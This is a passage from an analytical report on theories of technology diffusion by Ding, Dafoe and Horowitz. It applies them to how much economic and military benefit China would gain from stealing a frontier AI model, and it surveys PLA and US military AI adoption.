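Ding proposes a different theory, first in his doctoral thesis and then in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). It applies to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve continually, are used across most of the economy and need other inventions to go with them. Ding explains in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that electricity raised productivity only after people had improved power generation, reorganised factories and invented appliances such as washing machines.

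Ding argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and electric cars are not. AI can predict when a car will need maintenance, but advances in electric cars don't improve AI. He also cites a study of job advertisements that found machine learning more likely to be a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

In Ding's view, no country can easily keep all the important innovations in such a broad technology to itself. Wherever the technology was invented, the country that spreads it through its own economy fastest gains the most. This takes many competent engineers who can adapt it to farms, factories and offices. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce them "skill infrastructure".

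| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthrough | Gradually, over decades |
| Where they appear | A few new industries | Most of the economy |
| What gives a country its advantage | A near-monopoly on innovation | Faster and wider adoption than its rivals |
| Which institutions matter most | Elite research and star inventors | Broad technical education and links between universities and firms |

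The theories overlap. A country that invents a technology may also learn to use it sooner, and a country with many engineers may be more likely to invent things. The theories differ most clearly when the inventor and the best user are different countries, so Ding looked for such cases.

### Three industrial revolutions

Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, tested both theories against the three industrial revolutions. For each, he asked when the gains arrived, how widely they spread, and whether the leading country stood out in invention or adoption.

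In Britain, the spinning jenny and the water frame appeared decades before the rapid rise in industrial output and total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra workers and machinery don't explain. That delay fits poorly with a theory in which the gains come early. Ding attributes Britain's rise to the gradual spread of iron machinery and the factory system through many industries. Britain had plenty of mechanics who could build and repair the machines, and mechanics' institutes taught more through evening lectures.

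Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain and grew faster than Germany, the leader in chemistry. Leading-sector theorists treat Germany's rise through its chemical industry as a model case. Ding attributes much of the difference in growth between the United States and Germany to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which let factories make standard components that fitted together without hand-finishing. American firms adopted both across almost every branch of manufacturing, and American universities trained large numbers of mechanical engineers.

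The United States did well even in chemistry. German universities dominated research, but American firms scaled up basic chemical processes across many industries. Ding has observed that the United States drew on German chemical research around the First World War, according to the GW Hatchet, his university's student newspaper. In that case, a country with more adaptable industry gained a great deal from ideas from abroad.

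Japan is the most useful test because many people, including prominent commentators, expected it to overtake the United States, and it never did. By the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry. Then its productivity growth stalled. In the 1990s its productivity kept pace with America's in the industries that made computers and communications equipment, but fell far behind in the industries that used the equipment heavily.

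This is easier to explain if the larger gains come from shops, banks and offices that use computers well than if dominance of a new industry is enough to raise the whole economy. Ding thinks the United States did better partly because its universities trained many more computer scientists and software engineers.

The evidence doesn't fully settle which theory is right. Ding's thesis treats iron and steam power as candidates for both leading sectors and general-purpose technologies, so identifying the important inventions isn't enough to choose between the theories. Supporters of leading-sector theory could also say that Japan dominated the wrong part of the computer industry, because much of the profit from personal computers in the 1990s went to the American companies Microsoft and Intel. Ding discusses this possibility, but either side can easily redefine the relevant industry after the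 result is known.

The book also includes a statistical test of whether countries with better software-engineering education computerised more. The test covers many countries besides the great powers. If those countries did computerise more, that would support the first link in Ding's argument, from skills to adoption. It would be weaker evidence for the second link, from adoption to economic leadership, because very few countries are ever in a position to become the world's leading economy. Rich countries also tend to have good universities and many computers, so a convincing test has to separate the effect of education from that of wealth.

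### Objections to the diffusion theory

The journal *Asia Policy* published four reviews of the book with Ding's reply in October 2025. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, mostly agree with Ding that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors. Daniel Drezner's agreement is notable because he had earlier written that great powers became dominant through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors, in a passage quoted in The Republic's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*.

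Drezner mainly objects that the theory explains the past better than it predicts the future. Unless governments can identify a general-purpose technology before it has spread, advising them to spread one is not much help. Ding replies that researchers have made some progress. One method counts how many kinds of patent use a technology's vocabulary, since a widely useful technology should appear in many of them. This may help identify AI as a candidate, but it can't predict which country will use AI best.

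Drezner also thinks the theory leaves out politics. People who expect to lose from a new technology may try to block it. Ding concedes that political conflict over education and training needs more study. He suggests that decentralised systems may adapt better, and that policies for wide adoption are hard to promote because each beneficiary gains only a little. A company seeking protection for a promising industry has a much stronger reason to lobby.

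Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, political scientists at the University of California, Irvine, want to know exactly which institutions help a technology spread. If researchers call a country's schools effective only because the technology did spread, the explanation is circular. Ding admits he doesn't specify the institutions, which have ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees. He says they all gave more people the engineering knowledge the technology required. That is a reasonable answer for a historian, but it makes the theory hard to test in advance.

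Another explanation, from David Kang, a specialist in East Asian politics, is that Japan was too small to overtake the United States. He says Japan had about a third of America's population, so it needed three times the output per person to match America's total output. China, with four times America's population, would need only a quarter of America's output per person.

Ding replies that the combination of economic size and efficiency matters, citing Beckley's net score. He puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and says its GDP per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American figure and its total GDP at 71 percent. China's GDP, he says, is only about 65 percent of America's, so China has further to go than Japan did.

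This comparison seems to mix two ways of converting currencies. If Japan had half of America's population and 85 percent of its output per person, its total output would have been about 43 percent of America's, not 71 percent. The 71 percent figure probably reflects the very strong yen of the mid-1990s. The choice of conversion reverses the conclusion. At purchasing power parity, Japan's net score would have peaked at about 36 percent of America's, below China's 44 percent in 2025. At market rates, Japan would have been roughly level with the United States, while China is now at 10 percent.

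The disagreement over Japan's size doesn't affect the contrast between industries that made computers and industries that used them. A small country can have high productivity in its banks and shops. But Kang may be right that a larger Japan would have been a more serious challenger, even with the same problems.

Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asks who decides that a technology has spread successfully. Systems that look complete to outsiders are often patchy, and people tend to overstate how well they work. This is especially relevant to China, where officials who have to meet the government's 2027 target for AI use will be tempted to count chatbots that nobody uses.

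### How widely firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. About 18 percent said they did in November 2025, and about 22 percent in July 2026.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the reluctant remain. In the simplest version, the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. Among American firms, the ratio of AI users to non-users rose from 18:82 to 22:78 in eight months, an increase of 28 percent. At that rate, half of firms would use AI by about the end of 2029 and 90 percent by about 2035. Rounding in the survey could move the second date by about two years either way.

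Some firms counted as using AI may also use it very little. A firm that occasionally asks a chatbot to draft a letter would count the same as one that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI. In August 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

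That result fits the theory that adoption takes years to pay off, but it isn't strong evidence for it. Competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers, so a useful technology may raise output without raising profits. Ding told the GW Hatchet that he didn't expect significant productivity gains from AI before 2030. If he is right, we can't tell from the disappointing profits of 2026 which country will eventually gain the most.

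The evidence is better for software, an industry in which adoption is relatively easy. For *Who is using AI to code?*, researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The sample included about 100,000 American developers and 12,000 from each of China, France, Germany, India and Russia. According to *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, a summary from the Austrian university IT:U, the share of American developers' functions that were AI-written rose from about 5 percent in 2022 to nearly 30 percent in the last quarter of 2024.

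The researchers estimate that this raised the number of code contributions by only 3.6 percent. Besides writing functions, programmers still have to decide what to build and check that it works. Experienced developers gained the most, which supports Ding's emphasis on skills. But AI systems have improved greatly since 2024, so the small gain is a poor guide to what the newest ones can do.

American developers used AI more than those in the other countries, though their lead was shrinking. GitHub is an imperfect place to compare the United States and China, because it leaves out companies' private code and the work that Chinese developers share on Chinese sites.

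Ding's evidence on Chinese firms is broader but older. In 2018 more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, at least double the Chinese share. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had begun using data-based predictions to improve their operations. Ding attributes the slow spread of cloud computing in China partly to internet controls and partly to large state-owned companies' worries about data security.

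These figures probably understate China's present position, and some of Ding's other evidence is out of date. He lists industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese firms were slow to adopt, but Chinese factories now install more of them each year than the rest of the world combined. He would probably reply that success in a few fields can hide weakness elsewhere, as Japan's success in electronics did. China has also spread high-speed rail and mobile payments successfully. Ding distinguishes rail, which a central government can build, from a general-purpose technology that millions of small businesses must each adapt.

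He also describes a shortage of trained people. China's pool of AI practitioners was less than half the size of America's, and its labour ministry estimated that the country needed five million more. Many Chinese universities have created AI degrees since 2018, but some lack the computers and data to give students practical experience. The current size of this gap is hard to know, since AI systems have begun doing some of the work these people would have done.

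### What each theory implies about theft

Under leading-sector theory, the theft of a frontier model looks expensive for the victim because it ends a monopoly. Suppose an American developer sells $20 billion of access to its model each year and spends $8 billion running it, leaving $12 billion to pay for research and reward investors. If a Chinese firm then offers the same model and the competition halves the price, the American developer's revenue falls to $10 billion and its surplus to $2 billion, assuming usage stays the same.

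But its customers save the $10 billion that the developer loses. If two-thirds of them are American, the United States loses only about $3.3 billion, which goes to foreign customers. The larger danger would be that the developer could no longer afford to train its next model.

Even this loss depends on the thief selling the model, despite the risk of exposure and the shortage of chips. The monopoly is also far from complete, since several American companies already sell competing frontier models and Chinese open-weight models are close behind. Leading-sector theory would predict a much greater loss if one company held a model that nobody could soon match.

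Diffusion theory makes the same theft look minor because access to the best model is not usually what holds an economy back. A simple calculation shows why:

gain in national output = share of output from firms using AI × average gain in those firms

Suppose that Chinese firms using AI account for 20 percent of the country's output, and that Chinese models make them 8 percent more productive. The national productivity gain is 1.6 percent. If a stolen model raised the gain in those firms from 8 to 10 percent, the national gain would rise to 2 percent. Doubling adoption with the existing Chinese models would instead raise the national gain to 3.2 percent.

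Wide adoption would also make the theft difficult to keep secret, because thousands of firms would need access to the model. Giving them a Chinese model trained on the stolen one would be less likely to expose the theft, but that model would have only part of the original's ability.

Ding argues that American politicians worry too much about leaks and too little about adoption, though he doesn't claim that leaks are harmless. He also argues that discouraging Chinese students from coming to the United States would shrink America's supply of engineers. According to the Republic, he expects the economic contest to depend on how well each country spreads AI over many decades. A model stolen in 2026 would be obsolete long before the end of that period.

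Access can still matter under this theory. A country with good engineers and adaptable firms may gain a lot from a technology it previously couldn't get. German chemistry was valuable to the United States for this reason. A stolen model would matter more to such a country than to one whose firms hardly use the models they already have. China falls somewhere between the two. It has many capable engineers, but it also has good models of its own, so the theft would improve its access only slightly.

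### A model that does the work of adoption

In all of Ding's cases, people had to do the work of adopting the technology, such as redesigning factories to use electric motors. A sufficiently capable AI system might do this work itself by studying a firm's records, writing the software the firm needs and training its staff. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own spread in this way. Ding's reply doesn't address this question, though it is probably the most important one for applying his theory to AI.

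Such a system would weaken the argument that skills are the bottleneck. Ding cites a 2023 Chinese report on why companies weren't using large models. According to the report, the models performed poorly on specialised industrial tasks, were expensive to adapt, and were hard to compare. A much better model could handle the specialised tasks and do much of the work of adapting and comparing models. It could also stand in for some of the missing AI specialists.

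China's shortage of chips would limit how many missing specialists it could replace with the model. A tenth of its compute could run 320,000 copies on long tasks. If each copy worked around the clock all week at the pace of a trained person, together they would do as much as 1.3 million people working 40 hours a week, or about a quarter of the five million specialists that China's labour ministry said were missing. China could close the rest of the gap only by taking chips away from other work.

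The model wouldn't remove every other obstacle. It would still need permission to read a state-owned company's confidential data, and censorship rules would still restrict what Chinese AI may produce. Managers would have to let it change their departments, and some would refuse because their jobs were at stake. A factory might need new machinery that takes a year to arrive. Software companies could probably adopt such a model fastest, and hospitals and heavy industry much more slowly.

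The value of the theft would also depend on how soon China could build an equally good model itself. Suppose a fifth of Chinese firms use AI and adoption is growing at the recent American rate. China then steals a model that makes adoption several times faster. Without the theft, Chinese developers would have produced an equally useful model six months later. The table compares the cases with and without the theft.

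| Effect of the model on the speed of adoption | Firms using AI after six months, with the theft | Without the theft | Lasting head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 27% | 23% | 3 months |
| Five times as fast | 39% | 23% | 4.8 months |
| Ten times as fast | 62% | 23% | 5.4 months |

The head start in the last column cannot exceed the original six-month lag, however good the model is, because China would have reached the same point by itself within that time. If adoption still takes years, a few months make little difference. This supports the diffusion theory's prediction even when the model performs much of the work.

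The prediction becomes much weaker if adoption takes less time than the lag. In the last row, China would go from 20 to 90 percent adoption in about a year, and for a while the share of its firms using AI would be nearly 40 percentage points higher than without the theft. If AI made each of those additional firms 10 percent more productive, and they were typical firms, China's output would briefly be about 4 percent higher. That is a large gain by ordinary economic standards, but far less than the 51 percent China would need to match America's net score at purchasing power parity.

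The calculation leaves out how China might use a temporary lead to gain a permanent one. For example, if the model helped Chinese firms solve their problems with memory chips, they could run more copies of it, which could help them improve the chips again. A six-month advantage might then grow instead of disappearing. But the United States would have the same model and far more chips, so it could begin the same process from a stronger position. The theft would shift the economic balance in China's favour only if Chinese firms put the model to work much faster than American firms did.

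## How armed forces turn a new technology into strength

A firm that ignores a useful technology loses customers to firms that use it, but an army may not find out that it has fallen behind until it fights. China's army has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Armed forces can own a new technology for years without fighting any better, so the military value of a stolen model depends heavily on how well its new owners can change their habits.

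In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz tried to explain why some armed forces adopt new ways of fighting and others don't. According to his adoption-capacity theory, a state adopts an innovation if it has enough money and a flexible enough military organisation, and who gains from the innovation depends on how much of each it requires.

### Money and the ability to change

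Horowitz distinguishes a technology from a military innovation, which is a major change in how armed forces organise themselves and fight. For example, a ship with a flat deck for aircraft is a technology, while using it as a mobile airfield to strike targets far beyond gun range is an innovation.

Financial intensity is his term for the money an innovation requires. He estimates it from the unit cost of the hardware and whether the underlying technology has commercial uses. In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he contrasts railways with stealth. Companies built dense railway networks to carry freight, so armies in many countries could use them and no state kept an advantage for long. Stealth has no commercial use, so a government that wants it must pay its full cost.

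Horowitz judges how much organisational change an innovation demands by asking two questions. The first is whether it disrupts a force's critical task, the job its members think they exist to do. The second is whether it threatens the standing of the people in charge, such as fighter pilots in an air force. A force's ability to make the changes demanded is its organisational capital. He expects more of it in forces that spend heavily on research and development, are young, and define their critical task broadly. Experiments give a force practice at changing, while age brings more rules and more people who can veto a change. A navy that thinks its job is to control the sea can accept a new kind of ship more easily than one that thinks its job is to win battleship duels.

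These signs are indirect, and they don't clearly favour either the United States or China. The United States spends about a sixth of its military budget on research and development, but its services are old and their branches are entrenched. China publishes no comparable figure. Horowitz warns that arguments about military culture can become circular, because it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried.

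The main finding of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary, is that expensive innovations favour rich states, but these states often struggle with organisationally complicated ones, which helps smaller, nimbler rivals.

| What the innovation demands | Horowitz's example | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Much money, little reorganisation | Nuclear weapons | Rich states |
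| Little money, much reorganisation | Suicide bombing | Young, flexible groups |
| Much of both | Carrier warfare | Very few states |

An innovation that demands little of either should spread quickly and give nobody a lasting advantage.

### Aircraft carriers

Britain built the first true aircraft carrier in 1918. Its navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and its admirals had made their careers on them, so they saw the carrier's planes as spotters for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships. They realized that the planes could do the attacking themselves, and by 1942 their carriers were deciding battles between fleets that never came within sight of each other.

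By then every navy knew how carriers were used, but very few could operate one. The crew has to launch and recover planes on a moving deck while the ship coordinates with its escorts and other aircraft. The Soviet Union tried for decades and, in Horowitz's judgement, failed. China bought an unfinished Soviet carrier from Ukraine in 1998 and put it into service in 2012. In 2018 Horowitz wrote that after two decades of work the Chinese navy was only beginning to build real competence. It has since commissioned two more carriers, the latest in November 2025. A determined state can evidently build organisational capital if it has the money and is willing to wait, but already having a ship did little to shorten China's wait.

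Most navies never tried to build a carrier fleet. According to Air University Press' review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, some dropped out of naval competition, some allied themselves with the United States, and others looked for cheaper ways to threaten carriers. Submarines and anti-ship missiles became a far more popular response than carrier fleets.

A state that can't make good use of frontier AI has similar options. It can rely on an ally that can, or jam the data links and deceive the sensors that an enemy's AI depends on. It could also steal a model, but that would help only if money or know-how were the obstacle.

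### Battleships, bombs and terrorist groups

Another of Horowitz's cases is HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906. The battleship was so superior that it made every earlier one obsolete, including Britain's own. This eventually helped Germany, which had fewer old battleships to replace and could start almost level with Britain in the new type. An innovation can therefore hurt the leading power by devaluing the forces it already has, even if that power invented it.

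Nuclear weapons are expensive to develop, but armed forces need little reorganisation to use them, since a few specialists can look after them and even a crude bomb is enormously powerful. A state can also spread the expense over many years. Horowitz argues that the cost kept most states from building the weapons and widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. The cost has fallen as scientific knowledge has spread, which has allowed more states to build them. Many countries that could have built a bomb chose American protection instead and accepted the obligations of an alliance.

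Suicide bombing, by contrast, costs almost nothing, but a group that adopts it has to reorganise how it recruits and accept the loss of trained members. Al-Qaeda, a younger group, adopted it, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long-established methods, never did.

The comparison also suggests that stealing a design helps most when the innovation is expensive to develop and easy to adopt, as nuclear weapons were, and least when the hard part is learning to work differently.

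### What a stolen model saves an army

A frontier model belongs mostly in that less promising category. Stealing one saves hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs but none of the work of fitting it into an armed force. Suppose a commander wants AI to help find enemy ships. Engineers first have to connect the model to radar, satellite and drone feeds with different formats and levels of secrecy. Testers have to learn how often it mistakes a tanker for a destroyer, and how much worse it gets when an enemy is jamming or feeding it false signals. Officers then have to write the procedures, train people to follow them, and decide how far to trust the output, because crews will ignore a model they distrust and may fire on a tanker if they trust it too much.

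Someone also needs the authority to act on what the model finds. Suppose analysts take 60 minutes to find a ship in the images, senior officers take 90 minutes to approve an attack, and preparing and flying the missile takes 30 minutes.

| | Analysis | Approval | Missile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 min | 90 min | 30 min | 180 min |
| Domestic model | 10 min | 90 min | 30 min | 130 min |
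| Stolen model | 6 min | 90 min | 30 min | 126 min |
| No AI, local approval | 60 min | 15 min | 30 min | 105 min |
| Domestic model, local approval | 10 min | 15 min | 30 min | 55 min |

The stolen model saves only four minutes more than the domestic one, while letting a local commander approve the attack saves 75. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) might find that change hard because a political commissar shares authority with each unit's commander and party committees make the major decisions. The example assumes that the domestic model can find the ship. If only the stolen one could, the theft would matter much more.

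Horowitz's theory therefore implies that theft favours states with flexible armed forces and little money to develop their own AI. China is hardly short of money for AI, and it can get a good model without theft. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. According to the theory, the outcome for China depends mainly on which armed forces reorganise faster, and a stolen model has little effect on that.

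An army that steals a model can use it without the developer's consent or conditions. Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to sort through drone video, but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. But an army using stolen weights can't ask the developer's engineers for help when the model fails.

### An engine rather than a weapon

In the 2018 article, Horowitz argues that AI is more like the combustion engine than a missile or a tank, because it is an enabling technology that goes into many other things. AI can steer vehicles without a human pilot, interpret information such as drone video, and help commanders coordinate a battle. He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, but his argument fits today's general models better, since one model can do many kinds of work.

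No single innovation corresponds to AI, so his theory can't give one answer about who gains. He works through two scenarios. In one, the AI that armed forces need is close to what companies build for their customers. It then spreads quickly, as railways did, and the first state to use it has little time to benefit. Armed forces end up with systems of similar quality and compete through numbers or better ways of using them. He illustrates the stakes with the Battle of France in 1940, when both sides had tanks, radios and aircraft but the Germans had a better idea of how to combine them.

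In the other scenario, the important systems have no civilian counterpart. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed might be such a system. Rivals would have to steal it or work out how to imitate it, so the first to build it would keep its advantage longer. Horowitz adds that very high computing costs would have a similar effect even for commercial AI, because most countries could then obtain it only through trade, agreements or espionage.

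A frontier language model fits neither scenario neatly. It is a commercial product but very expensive to train, and open-weight models that are nearly as capable are free. Theft is worth more in the second scenario, but the weights of a general model wouldn't include battle-management software that a defence contractor had built around it. A thief who wanted that software would have to break into the contractor's systems as well.

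### Electricity and the long delay

*Engines of power* (2023), which Jeffrey Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe of the AI company DeepMind, applies Ding's theory of economic diffusion from the previous section to war. The two expect a technology such as electricity to affect armed forces slowly and in many areas at once, partly by making the factories that supply them more productive. They call this process a general-purpose military transformation. States with a strong civilian industry in the technology should gain most, because that industry has the engineers and equipment.

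They tested this on electricity between the mid-nineteenth century and the First World War. Armed forces got searchlights, telephones, radio and electrical control of naval guns, and later weapons mass-produced in electrified factories, rather than the electric death rays that commentators at the time expected.

Armed forces took decades to make full use of radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet received wireless sets in 1900, and by 1914 the Royal Navy had a patchy global network. Germany's air force didn't have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard their ships. Staffing was also difficult because an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month before the war, while a civilian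 with similar skills earned about $100.

The main comparison is between Britain and Russia. Russia jammed Japanese radio in 1904, one of the first uses of electronic warfare, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on foreign suppliers, which the First World War cut off. In August 1914 one of the two Russian armies at Tannenberg had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans learned its marching orders and took about 100,000 Russian prisoners.

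Russia's problem could have been general backwardness, so Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. Russia did much better with them. It entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines and had launched the world's first submarine minelayer. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships during the war, while one class of Russian submarines sank eight in 1916–17.

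This evidence is only suggestive. The comparison rests on a handful of sinkings, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that Russian submarines also suffered from dependence on German engines. Historians blame the defeat at Tannenberg on quarrelling generals and poor supply as well as bad communications. Ding and Dafoe also accept that a single case has limits and that AI differs from electricity, for example in its ability to act by itself.

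### Where the two accounts disagree

Ding and Dafoe present their theory partly as an answer to Horowitz, who suggests that commercial AI could spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces. They reply that owning one electric generator doesn't electrify an army, and that a technology driven by civilian industry can widen the gap if the strongest armed forces also have the strongest industry behind them. They also think that AI will take much longer to transform warfare than the ten to twenty years some forecasts predict.

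Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe less than it first appears. His claim about levelling depends on several conditions, including the cost of computing, and he says repeatedly that organisation determines what a technology is worth. They differ mainly over what holds a laggard back. Horowitz thinks it is usually the armed force's own habits and hierarchy, so a well-run army in a modest economy could do well. Ding and Dafoe think even a keen and capable army will fail without civilian industry to draw on, as they believe Russia's did.

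Ding and Dafoe's theory implies that a victim should worry less about theft by North Korea or Russia, which lack AI industries of any size and would gain little from a stolen model. The implication for China is less clear. It has excellent engineers and makes most of the world's small drones, but it is short of chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* reports that DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China has only 5 percent of America's compute, which is lower than most outside estimates. China's industrial base looks well suited to putting modest AI into many cheap machines, but not to running the largest models for everyone.

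### What the Chinese armed forces are buying

The best public evidence on the PLA's use of AI comes from its purchasing notices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published two studies of them. In one, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 and studied a large subset on command, intelligence and targeting. The requests range from tools that predict unrest from news and social media to a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many are for finding American ships and submarines or countering American satellites.

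Probasco and colleagues cite the Pentagon's view that "system destruction warfare" is probably the main theory guiding how China would fight. The aim is to paralyse an enemy by hitting its sensors, communications and command posts rather than destroying its forces one by one. A related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, relies on AI to help find weak points in these systems.

Most of the requests have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none is for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues read this as a sign of experimentation and quick revision. Under Horowitz's theory, willingness to experiment would be a good sign of organisational capital. But requests show only what the military wants, and an army that hadn't yet reorganised anything would also ask for many cheap prototypes. The data also exclude classified programmes, which may be more advanced.

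The PLA particularly wants decision-support systems to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. If this works, AI would supply some of the organisational capital needed to adopt it, and a better model might help more than Horowitz's theory suggests. But officers who struggle to judge a battle will probably also struggle to judge the system's advice about it.

The other CSET study, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), found 2,857 AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations over the same two years. Only 338 organisations won more than one. State-owned companies and defence research institutes made up 11 of the top 15 winners, and they still dominate by value, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. Newer suppliers won 764 contracts. Examples in the South China Morning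 Post's *China's growing civilian-defence AI ties will challenge US, report says* include a drone maker in Chengdu that sold the PLA a full combat system. The PLA is thus drawing on civilian industry, as Ding and Dafoe say it must, though traditional contractors remain its main suppliers.

In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that asked for tools built on DeepSeek's language models. It found that some pilot projects had begun and that private companies had won most of the contracts. The PLA's platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so these documents are a minute share. That share is a poor measure of AI's importance, since most notices in any army's procurement system are for things like spare parts and food. According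 to the Taipei Times (2025), a separate Reuters review found that PLA affiliates were seeking and using Huawei chips, though Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China adds later records and an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a notice from October 2024 asked for Zhipu's models on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A notice from July specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range. The committees didn't identify any live operation that used DeepSeek.

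The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed, so the finding does not establish whether Zhipu does military work. The United States restricted the company's access to American technology in 2025, saying it had helped the PLA with AI research. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, said that decision "lacked factual basis", according to The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute that Britain*.

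PLA researchers already use American models without stealing their weights. Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* describes a Reuters investigation from August 2026 into academic papers by military-linked scientists. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown analyst who studied more than 60 of the papers, said the scientists were transferring the reasoning of Western models to smaller ones they could run locally. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* reports China's reply that US companies had benefited from similar practices. Stolen weights would improve this work, but the PLA can already do it without them.

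Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, thinks the PLA probably prefers models that it has adapted to intelligence work, because general models have limits there. It also warns in *Artificial Eyes* that models trained to conform with Communist Party ideology could make Chinese intelligence analysis less objective. A stolen American model would not share that bias, but analysts might still not dare to pass on conclusions that contradicted the party, and no model can change that.

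### American programmes and their obstacles

The United States has been adopting military AI for longer. Project Maven began in 2017, and its successor, the Maven Smart System, helps commanders combine intelligence and choose targets. Horowitz thought the original project was relatively easy to adopt because nobody's status depended on watching drone video by hand. Larger changes met more resistance. The Navy tested the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, but then chose to build a drone to refuel piloted fighters instead of an armed successor. Horowitz compared the danger to the experience of the Royal Navy, which invented the aircraft carrier but lost its lead to navies that used it better.

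Some later programmes aimed at this problem. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* notes that Chinese efforts resemble two of them, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) and the Replicator Initiative. CJADC2 is meant to link sensors and weapons across all the services. The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023 and planned to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

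American policy also requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This rule can slow adoption, but it may also prevent accidents that would make soldiers stop trusting the system. The two armed forces seem to face similar problems, and public evidence doesn't show which is solving them faster. China has published many small requests, and the United States has more experience using these systems in real operations, but neither fact shows how well the two forces would fight each other with AI.

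### Does software spread faster than ships?

A sceptic could say that the history of carriers and radio sets is a poor guide to software. A navy has to build a ship and a company has to wire a factory, but a soldier can install a new program in minutes, and anyone who can write a question can use a language model. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release.

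This objection is partly right. Ding and Dafoe wrote before language models came into wide use, and the delays of several decades they described now look too long for office work and intelligence analysis. Horowitz had already expected software to spread more easily than hardware. Much of the work of adoption also has to be done only once. An army that has connected its data, written its procedures and trained its staff around a Chinese model can replace it with a stolen one by running a new round of tests. The PLA's request for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen suggests that it wants to be able to switch between models.

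Any such replacement still has to happen quickly. Given the six-month lead and the formula from the section on computing power, a newly released model is worth 18 to a thief who uses it at once, and less to an army that needs time to put it to use.

| Starting point | Delay before use | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in use, so the army must do all the work | 24 months | 0 |
| Chinese model in use, slow replacement | 6 months | 0 |
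| Chinese model in use, faster replacement | 3 months | 4.5 |
| Chinese model in use, replacement in a month | 1 month | 12.5 |

The three- and six-month rows match the deadlines in the PLA's published requests. At that pace a stolen model would deliver at most a quarter of its possible value. The PLA would presumably move faster with a stolen frontier model, so it might get more of that value, especially if a small unit used the model by itself.

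How fast an army can safely replace a model also depends on what the model does. If it drafts reports, a month of testing may be enough, because someone will read the reports and can catch errors. If it recommends targets, the new model may make different mistakes, and crews would have to relearn when to doubt it. A better model could therefore make a unit perform worse for a while. Governments can shorten the testing, and in a war they probably would, but they would then be relying on a system that a rival had built and whose failures they hadn't yet seen.

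## What past technology theft did for the thief

An army that installs a stolen model still has to learn to use it, and earlier thieves of technology had the same problem. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, American agents travelled around Britain looking for new machines and for skilled workers who could run and maintain them, because a machine was of little use in a town where nobody could repair it.

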